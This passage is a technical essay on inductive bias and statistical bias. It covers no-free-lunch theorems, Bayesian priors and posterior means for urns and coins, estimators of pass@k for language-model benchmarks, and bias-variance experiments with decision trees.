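Mitchell's argument concerns a learner that treats all concepts alike. In the 1990s, Cullen Schaffer and David Wolpert proved results that apply to every learner, including those with strong preferences. Schaffer's *A Conservation Law for Generalization Performance* (1994) showed that good performance in some learning situations must be offset by an equal amount of bad performance in others. Wolpert's *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms* (1996) showed that, loosely speaking, for any two learners, as many target concepts favor one as favor the other. Both results, which became known as no-free-lunch theorems, concern errors on cases outside the training set.

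*The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) gives a small example. Someone eats oatmeal on three mornings and predicts each time whether it will be tasty, knowing only how the earlier bowls turned out. There are eight possible histories and 2⁷ = 128 prediction rules. Each rule is right every time in one history, wrong every time in another, wrong once in three others and wrong twice in the remaining three. The rules "the same as yesterday" and "the opposite of yesterday" therefore have the same overall record.

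The pairing argument gives the same result for the emails. Whatever a learner answers for an unseen instance, that answer is wrong under half of the concepts that fit the data. After the four emails in the first table, 268,435,456 concepts remain. The rule "contains a link and mentions money" agrees with one of them on all 28 unseen instances and disagrees with another on all 28, and on average it is wrong on half of them.

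Wolpert's best-known illustration compares cross-validation with anti-cross-validation. Cross-validation, a standard way to choose between learners, tests them on examples held out from training and picks the one with the fewest errors. Anti-cross-validation runs the same test but picks the one with the most errors. Averaged over all targets, the two methods do equally well on unseen cases.

The equality holds when each answer is simply right or wrong, but Wolpert (1995) noted that it can fail for squared error. In the email example, answering 1/2 for an unseen instance gives a squared error of 1/4 whatever the truth is, while answering 0 or 1 gives an average of 1/2. The plain lookup therefore has a lower squared error than the conjunction learner on the uniform average, but only because it answers 1/2 for unseen instances instead of choosing 0 or 1.

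### What the uniform average assumes

Averaging over all concepts equally is the same as assuming that a fair coin toss determined each instance's label. Knowing 31 labels would then not help predict the 32nd, and no learner could do better than chance. Rao, Gordon and Spears (1995), in *For Every Generalization Action, Is There Really an Equal and Opposite Reaction?*, accepted Schaffer's law but objected that its way of adding up performance is relevant only in a uniformly random universe. Sterkenburg and Grünwald agree, and say that the uniform average in effect assumes that learning is impossible.

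Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, replies that he uses the uniform distribution as a tool for comparing learners and never advocated it as a belief about the world. He also argues that saying the world is not uniform does not help anyone choose a learner, because a non-uniform world could just as well favor anti-cross-validation. A learner does well only if its preferences match how the world departs from uniformity, and the user has to argue that they do.

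This seems right, but it does not show that all learners are equally good. Sterkenburg and Grünwald point out that anyone who claims they are must also defend the weights used in the average. They keep a more modest result that needs no average. For every learner that takes only data as input, there is a situation in which it does badly and another such learner does well.

Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff induction*, recounts an argument by the philosopher Hilary Putnam that shows how to construct such a situation. The argument applies to any computer program that predicts the next digit in a sequence of 0s and 1s by giving each a probability. At every step, we choose as the next digit one to which the program gave a probability of at most 1/2. The program never learns this sequence, however long it runs. But the sequence is computable, so a second program could predict every digit correctly.

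### Guarantees relative to a model

Sterkenburg and Grünwald's main reply is that many standard learning methods need two inputs, the data and a model, which is the set of rules the user is willing to consider. Empirical risk minimization, for example, picks the rule in the model that makes the fewest errors on the training examples. It has no definite inductive bias until the user supplies a model, so it makes little sense to ask whether it suits the world in general. One can ask instead whether it makes good use of the model.

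It does, if the examples are independent draws from the same source as the future cases. For a model with a finite number of rules |F| and n examples, the expected error rate exceeds that of the best rule in the model by at most:

√(ln|F| / (2n))

Suppose emails have 20 features instead of five, and the learner has 1,000 examples. There are 3²⁰ conjunctions, about 3.5 billion, and the formula gives 0.105, so the chosen conjunction's expected error rate is at most 10.5 percentage points higher than the best one's, whatever the truth is. If the model instead contains every concept on the 1,048,576 possible instances, the formula gives about 19. An error rate cannot exceed 1, so a bound of 19 rules nothing out.

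The opposite method, which picks the rule with the most training errors, approaches the worst rule in the model equally fast. Sterkenburg and Grünwald conclude that there is good reason to minimize training errors rather than maximize them and, by a similar argument, to prefer cross-validation to its opposite.

This appears to contradict the theorem that both methods do equally well on average. Wolpert's explanation is that such guarantees include errors on instances already seen and average over possible data sets while holding the truth fixed. He calls this averaging backwards, because the user has one known data set and an unknown truth. The definition of statistical bias uses the same kind of average, so his objection would apply to it too.

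Sterkenburg and Grünwald doubt that including seen instances in the error makes much difference. With 40 yes-or-no features, equally likely instances and fewer than a million examples, it changes the expected error by less than about one in a million. They reconcile the guarantee with the theorem differently. If a coin toss decides the label of each of a trillion instances, practically every rule in the model is wrong half the time. The best rule is then almost as bad as the worst, so it hardly matters which one a method finds. The guarantee and the theorem are both true, but the guarantee is useful only if the model contains a good rule.

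A learner also has less need to generalize when the same cases recur often. A standard textbook's version of the theorem shows that any learner that has seen no more than half of the instances will do badly in some situation, and in its worst case all instances are equally likely. *Overfitting has a limitation* (2025) points out that this limit no longer applies if some inputs are known to be common enough relative to others, and derives a version for uneven inputs. If three of the 32 kinds of email made up 95% of the mail, a lookup table would soon do well without generalizing.

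Sterkenburg and Grünwald concede that their reply leaves the choice of model unjustified. Any reason to expect a model to contain a good rule rests on earlier experience, and therefore on earlier assumptions that themselves need justification. They regard this as the old problem of induction, which the theorems neither solve nor make worse. *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about structural risk minimization, which lets the user assign weights to the hypotheses. The method's guarantees are also relative to a restrictive choice made beforehand.

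They also concede that separating method from model works poorly for deep learning. A large neural network can represent almost any continuous function, so the model alone rules out very little. Much of the inductive bias comes from the training procedure, which tends to find simple functions among the many that fit the data.

### Whether real data look random

In *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases*, Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) answer with evidence about the data people actually want to learn from. They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given output. There are few short programs, so at most one in 512 strings of a given length can be produced by a program at least ten bits shorter than the string. Labels chosen by coin tosses are therefore almost always incompressible.

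The email example roughly illustrates this. Specifying an arbitrary concept takes 32 bits, one for each instance, but if the sender and receiver have agreed to use conjunctions, 8 bits are enough to specify any of the 243.

Goldblum and colleagues used trained neural networks to compress the labels of real data sets. If a network predicts the labels well, they take less space to store, because one can record just the network and corrections to its predictions. Even counting the network's size, this method saved a great deal of space on most of the tables they tried and on two standard image collections. We can therefore rule out, with very high confidence, that those labels were uniformly random.

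They then tested whether a single inductive bias could suit unrelated problems. They turned each row of data tables on subjects such as airline delays and advertising clicks into an image with one pixel per feature, and trained networks designed for photographs on these images. Such networks are built on the assumption that neighboring pixels are related, which is meaningless for columns in a table. The networks predicted well anyway, and an error bound based only on how compressible they were after training came close to their actual error.

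This is good evidence against the common argument from the theorems that each new problem needs its own specially designed learner. Learners still need an inductive bias, though, and Goldblum and colleagues do not claim otherwise. They prove their own no-free-lunch theorem, which states that no classifier of limited size can do appreciably better than chance on a large enough set of random labels. The learner they recommend also has an inductive bias toward simple functions.

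Wolpert had already answered an earlier argument of this kind by writing that preferring short programs amounts to choosing a particular prior. Once someone has chosen a prior, he wrote, it is no surprise that some learners do better than others. Putnam's sequence also shows that compressibility makes learning possible for some learner without guaranteeing that any particular learner will succeed. A program can generate the sequence by running the predictor and choosing a digit the predictor did not favor, so the sequence is highly compressible if the predictor is short.

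What counts as simple also depends on the language used to describe the possibilities. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, note that any prior can be described as a preference for simplicity, given a code that assigns the shortest names to the possibilities it favors. They propose measuring simplicity relative to the information a learner already has. This makes the choice of language less arbitrary, but that choice is still an inductive bias.

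Learning the right bias from past problems, as evolution may have done, itself requires a bias to start with. Ebtekar and colleagues consider an imaginary population in which each creature is born with a fixed function from the numbers 0 to 18 to the same numbers. Each day the environment presents a number, and only the creatures whose function returns that number survive. The first three days bring 4, 8 and 11. If the initial population contains every possible function in equal numbers, the survivors are right about those three numbers but no better than chance at a new one, so only one in 19 survives the fourth day. If simple functions are more common from the start, more of the creatures survive.

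## An urn and a coin: how a prior produces statistical bias

A prior fixes in advance how much weight a single learner gives each possibility, just as the starting mix of functions did for the imaginary creatures. Because a prior is an inductive bias written as numbers, we can calculate exactly how much statistical bias it causes.

### Three priors for one urn

Yudkowsky's essay *Inductive Bias* describes an urn of ten balls, each red or white. Someone draws three balls without putting them back, and all three are red. The probability she assigns to the fourth being red depends on what she believed beforehand about how the balls got into the urn.

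Suppose she knew that the urn held five red balls and five white ones. After she has drawn three red balls, two of the remaining seven are red, so the probability that the next ball is red is 2/7.

Suppose instead she believed that someone had picked a number p at random between 0 and 1 and then made each ball red with probability p. The probability of three reds in a row is the average of p³ over that range, which is 1/4. The probability of four in a row is the average of p⁴, which is 1/5. Given three reds, the fourth ball is therefore red with probability (1/5)/(1/4) = 4/5.

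Or she may have believed that a monkey threw the balls in, choosing red with probability 1/4 each time, regardless of its earlier choices. The first three balls then carry no information about the fourth, so the probability that the fourth is red is still 1/4.

| Prior | First ball red | First three red | First four red | Fourth red, given three reds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five red, five white | 1/2 | 1/12 | 1/42 | 2/7 |
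| Random p | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/5 | 4/5 |
| Monkey | 1/4 | 1/64 | 1/256 | 1/4 |

The last column is the fourth column divided by the third. Each prior assigns a probability to every possible sequence of colors before any draw, and those probabilities determine the prediction after every draw. Before any draws, both the five-and-five prior and the random-p prior make any single ball equally likely to be red or white. But after three red balls, the probability that the next ball is red falls to 0.29 under the first prior and rises to 0.80 under the second. This is why Yudkowsky identifies inductive bias with the prior over whole sequences, not with the probability for one ball.

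Under a prior that gives all 1,024 color sequences of ten draws the same probability, the colors already drawn don't change the probability of the next one. The same is true of the monkey prior. This equal-probability prior is the coin-toss assumption behind the no-free-lunch average. People call both this prior and the random-p prior uniform, so they are easy to confuse. But the random-p prior is uniform over values of p and very uneven over sequences. It gives the all-red sequence a probability of 1/11, and any particular sequence with five reds a probability of 1/2,772. Because it gives lopsided sequences more probability, drawing a red makes another red more likely.

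People rarely know how an urn was filled. In the discussion below his essay, Yudkowsky points out that a mixture of priors is itself a prior over sequences. If each of these three priors starts with a third of the weight, the probability of a fourth red after three reds is 0.65. The three reds raise the weight on the random-p prior from 0.33 to 0.72, but the rule for updating the weights was set before the first draw.

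### The statistical bias of a posterior mean

These predictions do not yet have a statistical bias, because we have not specified a true value to compare them with. For a coin, the true value can be its unknown chance of heads, p. After k heads in n tosses, the obvious estimate of p is k/n, which is unbiased. Someone with a uniform prior on p can instead use the posterior mean, which is the average of the possible values of p, weighted by how probable each is after seeing the tosses.

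After k heads, the posterior density of p is proportional to pᵏ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ. The area under pᵃ(1 − p)ᵇ between 0 and 1 is a!b!/(a + b + 1)!, so:

posterior mean = [(k + 1)!(n − k)!/(n + 2)!] / [k!(n − k)!/(n + 1)!] = (k + 1)/(n + 2)

Three heads in three tosses give 4/5, as in the urn. Since k averages np, the errors of this estimator are:

statistical bias = (np + 1)/(n + 2) − p = (1 − 2p)/(n + 2)

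variance = np(1 − p)/(n + 2)²

mean squared error = [np(1 − p) + (1 − 2p)²]/(n + 2)²

The estimator behaves as if the user had seen two extra tosses, one head and one tail. *Bayes estimators* (Hoff, 2013) gives the general version, in which a beta prior, a curve on the range from 0 to 1 with two shape parameters a and b, leads to the estimate (k + a)/(n + a + b). This is a weighted average of k/n and the prior's mean, a/(a + b), in which the prior counts for as much as a + b tosses. A person who expects heads to be rare could choose a = 1 and b = 9, which adds one imaginary head and nine imaginary tails. The table compares the three estimators for ten tosses.

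| True p | Error of k/n | Bias, uniform prior | Error, uniform prior | Bias, rare-heads prior | Error, rare-heads prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.005 | +0.075 | 0.009 | +0.025 | 0.002 |
| 0.2 | 0.016 | +0.050 | 0.014 | −0.050 | 0.007 |
| 0.5 | 0.025 | 0 | 0.017 | −0.200 | 0.046 |

With the uniform prior, the posterior mean has a smaller error than k/n when p is between about 0.14 and 0.86, and a larger error outside that range. Averaged over all values of p, its error is 1/(6(n + 2)) and that of k/n is 1/(6n), so k/n needs two more tosses to reach the same average error. The rare-heads prior gives much better estimates than k/n when heads are in fact rare, but at p = 0.5 its error is nearly twice that of k/n.

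All these posterior means are consistent, because the imaginary tosses matter less as real ones accumulate. Consistency can fail if the prior gives no probability to the true value. If someone is certain that p is below 0.3, her prior expresses an absolute inductive bias, and her posterior mean stays below 0.3 however many heads she sees.

The same arithmetic applies to normal data. With a normal prior centered on zero, the posterior mean is the sample mean multiplied by a fraction between zero and one. Ridge regression extends this to many coefficients, with the penalty λ equal to the noise variance divided by the prior variance.

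After ten tails in ten tosses, the unbiased estimate k/n is 0, which amounts to concluding that heads are impossible. The MIT lecture notes *Bayes estimation* (2003) point out that, under squared error, no prior that gives some probability to values strictly between 0 and 1 can produce this estimate. In another of the notes' examples, someone tosses a coin twice to estimate p², the chance that two tosses both come up heads. The unbiased estimate is 1 after two heads and 0 otherwise, even after one head and one tail, a result that is possible only if p² is greater than zero.

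### Why an estimator cannot usually be both Bayes and unbiased

The conflict between using a prior and avoiding bias is general. An estimator is Bayes for a given prior if no other estimator has a smaller expected error, averaged over the possible truths, weighted by the prior, and over the data they might produce. Under squared error, the Bayes estimator is the posterior mean. If the prior is proper, meaning its total probability is 1, this estimator is biased unless its expected error is zero.

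In Hoff's proof, θ is the unknown quantity, T is its estimator, and E is the average over both θ and the data. Suppose that T is both Bayes and unbiased.

Because T is the posterior mean, θ averages T for any given data. Hence E[Tθ] = E[T²].

Because T is unbiased, T averages θ for any given truth. Hence E[Tθ] = E[θ²].

Adding the two equations gives 2E[Tθ] = E[T²] + E[θ²], so:

E[(T − θ)²] = E[T²] − 2E[Tθ] + E[θ²] = 0

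This version needs the averages of T² and θ² to be finite, and the MIT notes give a longer proof that doesn't.

The coin shows why an estimator that makes errors can't be both unbiased and a posterior mean. If p is uniformly distributed, its variance is 0.083. Over ten tosses, the variance of k/n is 0.100, because an unbiased estimate adds noise to the true value. The variance of the posterior mean is 0.069, because it moves away from the prior mean only as far as the evidence justifies. An estimator with both properties would need a variance at least as large as that of p and also no larger, which is possible only if it always equals p.

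Zero error is possible in special cases. If someone knows that a coin has either two heads or two tails, one toss shows which, and k/n is then both the Bayes estimator and unbiased. With an ordinary coin, no data can identify p with certainty. For example, two heads in two tosses could come from any p above zero.

Bickel and Blackwell (1967), in *A Note on Bayes Estimates*, extended the theorem from squared error to a wider class of error measures, using a definition of unbiasedness that depends on the measure. They also gave counterexamples that show the limits of the result.

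### Two directions of averaging

Unbiased estimators and posterior means are both right on average, but they average over different groups. Suppose a factory makes coins whose chances of heads are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and an inspector tosses each coin ten times. An unbiased estimator is right on average among coins with the same true chance of heads, while the posterior mean, with the factory's even spread as the prior, is right on average among coins that showed the same number of heads.

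| Coins in the group | Average p | Average k/n | Average posterior mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| All coins with p = 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| All coins that gave 8 heads | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.75 |

Among coins with the same p, k/n is right on average and the posterior mean is too low by 0.05. If we instead group coins by the result they gave, the posterior mean is right on average and k/n is too high by 0.05. The results differ because unbiasedness is defined by averaging over the possible data for a fixed p, while the posterior mean is an average over the possible values of p given the observed data.

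Noorbaloochi and Meeden (2018), in *On Being Bayes and Unbiasedness*, formalize this by treating the two kinds of averaging as linear operators. One turns functions of the data into functions of the truth, and the other does the reverse. They show that the operators are adjoint, which roughly means that the average of T times θ is the same whichever kind of averaging is done first. The proof above relies on this.

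The second row applies to a person holding a coin that has just given eight heads. She knows the data but not the truth, which was Wolpert's reason for calling the other kind of average backwards. Unlike the first row, which holds for every factory, the second is correct only for this one. If most of the factory's coins were nearly fair, the coins that gave eight heads would have an average p much closer to 0.5, and the uniform prior would mislead her.

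### Flat priors and other measures of error

The theorem requires a proper prior. With normal data of variance 1 and a normal prior of variance τ² centered on zero, the posterior mean is n/(n + 1/τ²) times the sample mean. As τ² grows, this fraction approaches 1 and the statistical bias approaches zero. In the limit, the prior is flat over the number line and the posterior mean is the sample mean, which is unbiased and has a positive error. But a flat curve over an infinite line has infinite area, so it is not a proper probability distribution and the proof does not apply. For the coin, Hoff's formula gives k/n only if a and b are both zero, and no proper beta prior has those values.

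Some statisticians handle flat priors with a broader theory of probability, in which the chances of infinitely many separate possibilities need not add up to the chance of the whole. In *Unbiased Bayes Estimates and Improper Priors*, Consonni and Veronese find that part of the conflict returns in this setting. If the unknown quantity has a finite expectation, an estimator that is right on average in both directions must still match the truth, though in a weaker sense than before.

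Bias also depends on which errors the user wants to avoid, so the same prior can lead to a biased estimate or an unbiased one. With a uniform prior, the most probable value of p after the tosses is k/n, which is unbiased. Hoff calls this "sort of" the Bayes estimate for a person who cares only about being exactly right.

### Whether statistical bias is always bad

A Bayesian can argue that some statistical bias is rational, contrary to Yudkowsky's view that it is always bad in itself. The posterior mean has more error at values of p that the prior makes unlikely but less at the likely ones, and removing the bias would raise the expected error. On this view, a person's bias is a fault only if she could predictably improve her estimates using what she already knows.

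The coin table partly supports Yudkowsky, since at p = 0.05 squared bias makes up 0.0056 of the uniform-prior estimate's mean squared error of 0.0089. But as with the batting averages, nobody can subtract the bias without knowing the true value. The correction would be to subtract 0.075 when p is 0.05 and add 0.075 when p is 0.95, so his view is not much help in choosing an estimator.

The Bayesian reply also has a weakness, because "likely" means likely according to the prior. Hoff distinguishes two ways to defend the choice. A subjective Bayesian treats the prior as her beliefs and minimizes her expected error given the data. A pragmatic Bayesian treats it as a set of weights that are high where she most wants the estimator to do well. Under mild conditions, both get the same estimator. The pragmatic defense doesn't require anyone to believe the prior, but the rare-heads estimator still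 does badly if the coin is fair.

### Estimating pass@k

People who test AI models face the coin problem on every question. A language model chooses its words partly at random, so it may solve a problem on one attempt and fail on the next. Its chance of success, p, is unknown. A common measure is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k allowed attempts succeeds, which equals 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ for a single problem. Below, c is the number of successes a tester saw in n attempts.

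The obvious estimate puts c/n in place of p. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, showed that this plug-in estimate is biased, and used another formula to test OpenAI's programming model Codex:

unbiased estimate = 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n. The formula gives the share of those groups of k that contain at least one success. All k attempts in any particular group fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ, so on average the share equals the true value, 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

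With ten attempts, one success and k = 5, the results are:

unbiased: 1 − C(9, 5)/C(10, 5) = 1 − 126/252 = 0.50

plug-in: 1 − 0.9⁵ = 0.41

Neither of them involves a prior. The plug-in estimate is biased only because the curve 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ bends downward, so a c/n that is too low reduces the result more than one that is too high by the same amount raises it. The square root of a variance estimate was too low for the same reason.

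If p is 0.1, the true pass@5 is 0.41, which is also the plug-in estimate after one success in ten attempts. The unbiased estimate for one success has to be higher because ten attempts produce no successes 35% of the time, and both estimates are then 0. Over repeated samples, the plug-in estimate averages 0.35.

For one such problem, the plug-in estimate still has the smaller mean squared error, 0.086 against 0.107. A benchmark averages over many problems, though, which reduces variance but not bias, so the unbiased formula does better with seven or more problems like this one. Chen and colleagues had good reason to prefer the unbiased estimate, because Codex's benchmark had 164 problems, and at that size the typical errors would be 2.6 percentage points for the unbiased formula and 6.5 for the plug-in.

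### Priors for more attempts than anyone has made

The unbiased formula works only if n is at least k. With fewer attempts, no unbiased estimator exists, because the average of any estimate based on n attempts is a polynomial in p of degree at most n, while pass@k has degree k. A tester who can make only ten attempts per problem therefore can't estimate pass@60 without some statistical bias.

A uniform prior on each problem's success rate would be a poor choice. After ten failures in ten attempts, it gives a probability of k/(11 + k) that at least one of the next k attempts succeeds. This probability is 0.31 for five attempts and 0.85 for sixty, which is far too optimistic for a benchmark full of problems that the model can't solve. At large k, the result depends on how many problems have a very small chance of success, and the uniform prior fixes this in advance instead of estimating it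 from the data.

The alternative is to estimate the prior from all the problems together, much as the James-Stein estimate took its target from the other batters. Verine, Le Bronnec and colleagues do this in *Estimating Pass@k from Fewer Samples with Hierarchical Bayesian Priors*. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) also argues for a layered model, because a separate posterior for each question does not by itself give error bars for the whole benchmark. The fitting method can introduce its own bias. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that an earlier method, which sorted success rates into bins before fitting a beta distribution, gave estimates that were consistently too low because the bins were wider for small values.

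Tironi, Maia Polo and Mesquita (2026), in *Few Trials, Many Metrics*, fitted beta priors, or mixtures of up to four beta distributions, to the numbers of successes. They had 80 recorded attempts at every problem and gave each method only some of those attempts. The table shows the average error in pass@k, in percentage points, relative to the unbiased formula's estimate from all 80 attempts.

| Problems | Attempts allowed (k) | Plug-in | Unbiased formula | Fitted prior |
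|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition math, 20 models | no more than observed | 1.19 | 0.88 | 1.72 |
| Competition math, 20 models | more than observed | 4.89 | none exists | 2.91 |
| Newer competition math, 4 model settings | no more than observed | 0.95 | 0.68 | 1.68 |
| Newer competition math, 4 model settings | more than observed | 3.70 | none exists | 2.79 |
| 3,600 graduate-level questions | no more than observed | 1.42 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
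| 3,600 graduate-level questions | more than observed | 7.18 | none exists | 0.70 |

The unbiased formula was the most accurate wherever it could be used, and the fitted prior was the most accurate elsewhere. The comparison slightly favors the unbiased formula, since its error falls to zero by construction when it uses all 80 attempts. The fitted prior did best on the 3,600 questions, while the competition benchmarks had only 30 to 53 problems each. This would be expected if more problems give a better picture of how success rates vary, but the models and the difficulty differed too.

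Tironi and colleagues also tested pass^k, the probability that all k attempts succeed, which matters when users need a reliable system. Its curve bends upward, so the plug-in estimate is too high on average. The unbiased estimate is C(c, k)/C(n, k). For two attempts and k = 2, this is the estimator from the MIT notes that gave 0 after one head and one tail. With ten attempts per problem, the fitted prior cut the average error in pass^60 from 11.95 points to 4.89.

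### Ranking models with fewer attempts

Many testers mainly want to know which model is better. Hariri, Samandar and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Pass@k*, propose scoring models by their posterior mean success rate under a uniform prior. With N attempts at every question, the score is:

(N × average accuracy + 1)/(N + 2)

This rises with average accuracy, so it ranks the models exactly as plain averaging does, even though the prior pulls every score toward one half.

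Hariri and colleagues nonetheless report that their method settles rankings sooner than pass@k. They ranked 11 models on math competitions and counted how many attempts per question it took for the order to match the one from 80 attempts and stop changing. On HMMT 2025, their method took 44.2 attempts on average and the best version of pass@k took about 69.5. On BrUMO 2025, the averages were 27.1 and 48.5. On AIME 2025, the ranking had not settled after 80 attempts.

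The prior cannot cause this advantage, since plain accuracy has the same advantage. Part of the gap may also come from how the methods were compared, because the target was the accuracy ranking after 80 attempts and pass@k measures something else. For example, a model that always solves half the problems and never solves the rest has the same accuracy as one that solves every problem half the time, but a lower pass@8. In a later test of 20 models on HMMT 2025, the pass@2 and accuracy rankings still differed slightly after all 80 attempts.

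The posterior does add a measure of uncertainty, and that uncertainty can be large. Hariri and colleagues simulated two models with true success rates of 60.8% and 62.1% on 30 questions. After 80 attempts per question, the better model came out ahead 83.7% of the time. Reaching 95% confidence took about 199 attempts.

A tester can also use the posterior to decide which prompt to try next. *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (2025) directs each new attempt to the prompt whose outcome is least certain, and approaches its final estimates with fewer attempts. In one of its examples, an agent passed 17 of 27 web-search questions in a single run, but the most probable number of questions it could pass more than 90% of the time was only 6.

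A prior can change a ranking only if it contains information that differs between models. In *Ranking Reasoning LLMs under Test-Time Scaling*, Hariri, Hinczewski and colleagues (2026) took their prior from one run of greedy decoding, in which the model always picks its most probable next token. They added this run to one ordinary attempt per question and compared the resulting ranking of 20 models with the accuracy ranking from 80 ordinary attempts. The agreement score in the table is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones.

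| Benchmark | Agreement of greedy ranking with 80-attempt ranking | Change in average agreement from adding the prior | Reduction in scatter |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrUMO 2025 | 0.768 | +0.049 | 52% |
| AIME 2024 | 0.739 | +0.020 | 42% |
| AIME 2025 | 0.660 | +0.008 | 17% |
| HMMT 2025 | 0.635 | −0.022 | 16% |

The prior made the rankings steadier on all four benchmarks, but it pulled them toward the greedy order, and on HMMT that order was too far from the right one. Shrinkage would produce this pattern, but four benchmarks are too few to establish it. When Hariri and colleagues pooled the benchmarks, the greedy prior lowered the average agreement from 0.865 to 0.786. They advise testers to check on a small pilot sample whether greedy and ordinary attempts rank the models similarly, and to use the uniform prior if they don't.

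## Decision trees: both kinds of bias measured in one experiment

Unlike a coin's posterior mean, most learners have no short formula for their statistical bias, but a researcher can measure it by inventing a problem with known answers and training the learner on many samples from it. Dietterich and Kong did this with decision trees in 1995 to clarify the two uses of "bias" and to show that measuring statistical bias and variance can reveal what is wrong with a learner's inductive bias.

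### How a decision tree draws a boundary

A decision tree classifies a case by testing one feature at a time, such as whether x₁ is greater than 6. *Randomization Can Reduce Both Bias and Variance* (Liu and Mazumder, 2024) describes the usual way to grow one. The program tries the possible splits of the training examples, keeps the one that best separates the classes, and repeats this within each of the two groups. It never checks whether a poor first split would allow an excellent second one. The final groups are the tree's leaves, and each leaf predicts the most common class among its examples.

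With two features, every split is a vertical or horizontal line, so the leaves are rectangles with sides parallel to the axes. C4.5, the tree program that Dietterich and Kong used, tries small trees before large ones. Its inductive bias therefore favors classes that a few of these rectangles can separate.

A sloping boundary is harder, because a tree can only approximate it with a staircase. Suppose the true boundary is the diagonal of a square. A tree could cut the square into k equal vertical strips and split each strip once, at the height where the diagonal crosses its middle. It would misclassify 1/(4k) of the square. Classifying 99% of the square correctly this way takes 25 strips, which means 50 leaves. With 200 training examples, each leaf would have only four on average.

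### Statistical bias when answers are right or wrong

The usual definition of statistical bias is the average prediction minus the true value, but class labels have no average. Dietterich and Kong instead start from p, the probability that the learner misclassifies a given point after training on a random training set of a fixed size. At that point:

statistical bias = 1 if p is more than ½, and 0 otherwise

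variance = p − statistical bias

If 30% of the trees get a point wrong, its statistical bias is 0 and its variance is 0.3. If 80% get it wrong, its statistical bias is 1 and its variance is −0.2, because a fifth of the trees are right where most are wrong. The bias and variance always add up to p, the fraction of trees that get the point wrong. Summing them over many test points splits the average number of errors per tree into bias errors, which count the points that most trees get wrong, and variance errors, which make up the difference.

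Each test problem was a square 15 units on a side, divided into regions that belonged to different classes. For each problem, Dietterich and Kong drew 200 training sets of 200 correctly labeled points and trained the learner on each set. They tested all 200 trained classifiers on a grid of 22,801 points spaced 0.1 units apart.

### What the inductive bias should predict

Dietterich and Kong call an absolute inductive bias appropriate if the hypothesis space contains good approximations to the truth. A relative inductive bias is too strong if it makes the learner choose poor hypotheses over good ones that are available, and too weak if it gives little guidance among them. They predicted these consequences:

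| Absolute inductive bias | Relative inductive bias | Statistical bias | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appropriate | Too strong | High | Low |
| Appropriate | About right | Low | Low |
| Appropriate | Too weak | Low | High |
| Inappropriate | Too strong | High | Low |
| Inappropriate | About right | High | Moderate |
| Inappropriate | Too weak | High | High |

A learner with a strong inductive bias learns much the same rule from any sample, so its variance is low. If its hypothesis space contains nothing close to the truth, it should make many of the same errors each time. The pattern in the variance column doesn't always hold. *A Modern Take on the Bias-Variance Tradeoff* (2018) found that statistical bias and variance can both fall as neural networks get wider.

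The words "too strong" also combine two properties, how strong a preference is and whether it is correct. Turney, in *How to Shift Bias*, separates them with a very simple learner that guesses a yes-or-no label. With probability s it follows a built-in preference, and otherwise it copies a training label that is wrong with probability p. Turney uses the ordinary definitions of statistical bias and variance, with the labels coded as 0 and 1. For p = 0.1, his formulas give:

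| Strength of preference (s) | Size of statistical bias, correct preference | Variance, correct preference | Size of statistical bias, wrong preference | Variance, wrong preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

A full-strength preference removes all the variance, and a correct one also removes the statistical bias. A strong preference is therefore harmful only when it is wrong. A wrong preference of moderate strength produces the most variance, because the learner sometimes follows the preference and sometimes the data.

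### The four tests

Dietterich and Kong chose four cases to cover every combination of high and low statistical bias and variance. Three of the cases used the same map, which had six classes and only sloping boundaries.

| Learner and problem | Average errors | Bias errors | Variance errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| C4.5, sloping boundaries | 2,834 | 1,788 | 1,046 |
| C4.5 with at least 25 examples per leaf, sloping boundaries | 4,476 | 4,281 | 195 |
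| Nearest neighbor, sloping boundaries | 2,074 | 377 | 1,697 |
| C4.5, axis-parallel boundaries | 17 | 0 | 17 |

The last row shows C4.5 on a problem that suits it, because a small tree can represent those regions exactly. The average tree misclassified less than 0.1% of the test points. On the sloping map, the same program got 12% of the points wrong.

With only 200 examples, requiring at least 25 in each leaf limits a tree to eight leaves. The trees then varied much less from sample to sample, but bias errors more than doubled and made up 96% of the total.

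The nearest-neighbor learner gives each new point the label of the closest training example. It can represent boundaries of any shape, so Dietterich and Kong classify its absolute inductive bias as appropriate and its relative inductive bias as very weak. Moving one training example can shift the boundary nearby, which explains the learner's high variance. The learner still made fewer errors than C4.5 on this map, because the reduction in bias errors was larger than the increase in variance errors.

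Their diagnosis of the first row is less convincing. They call C4.5's absolute inductive bias inappropriate for the sloping map because none of the boundaries are parallel to an axis, but also say that very large trees would approximate the map well. By their own definition, that makes the absolute bias appropriate. They also found that C4.5's bias errors fell as the training sets grew, because the program then built larger trees. More data can override a preference for small trees but cannot expand the hypothesis space, so the problem seems to lie in the relative inductive bias. The table has no row for a relative bias that is both too strong and too weak, but C4.5's was both. It favored trees that were too small for this map and gave little guidance for choosing among the many large ones.

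### A boundary that trees cannot draw but can average

Two simpler problems, each with two classes and one straight sloping boundary, show more clearly where the table fails. On the first, C4.5 mostly approximated the boundary with vertical splits on x₁. It made 536 errors on average, of which 297 were bias errors and 239 were variance errors. On the second, where the boundary had a slope of exactly 1, it made 821 errors, of which only 177 were bias errors and 644 were variance errors.

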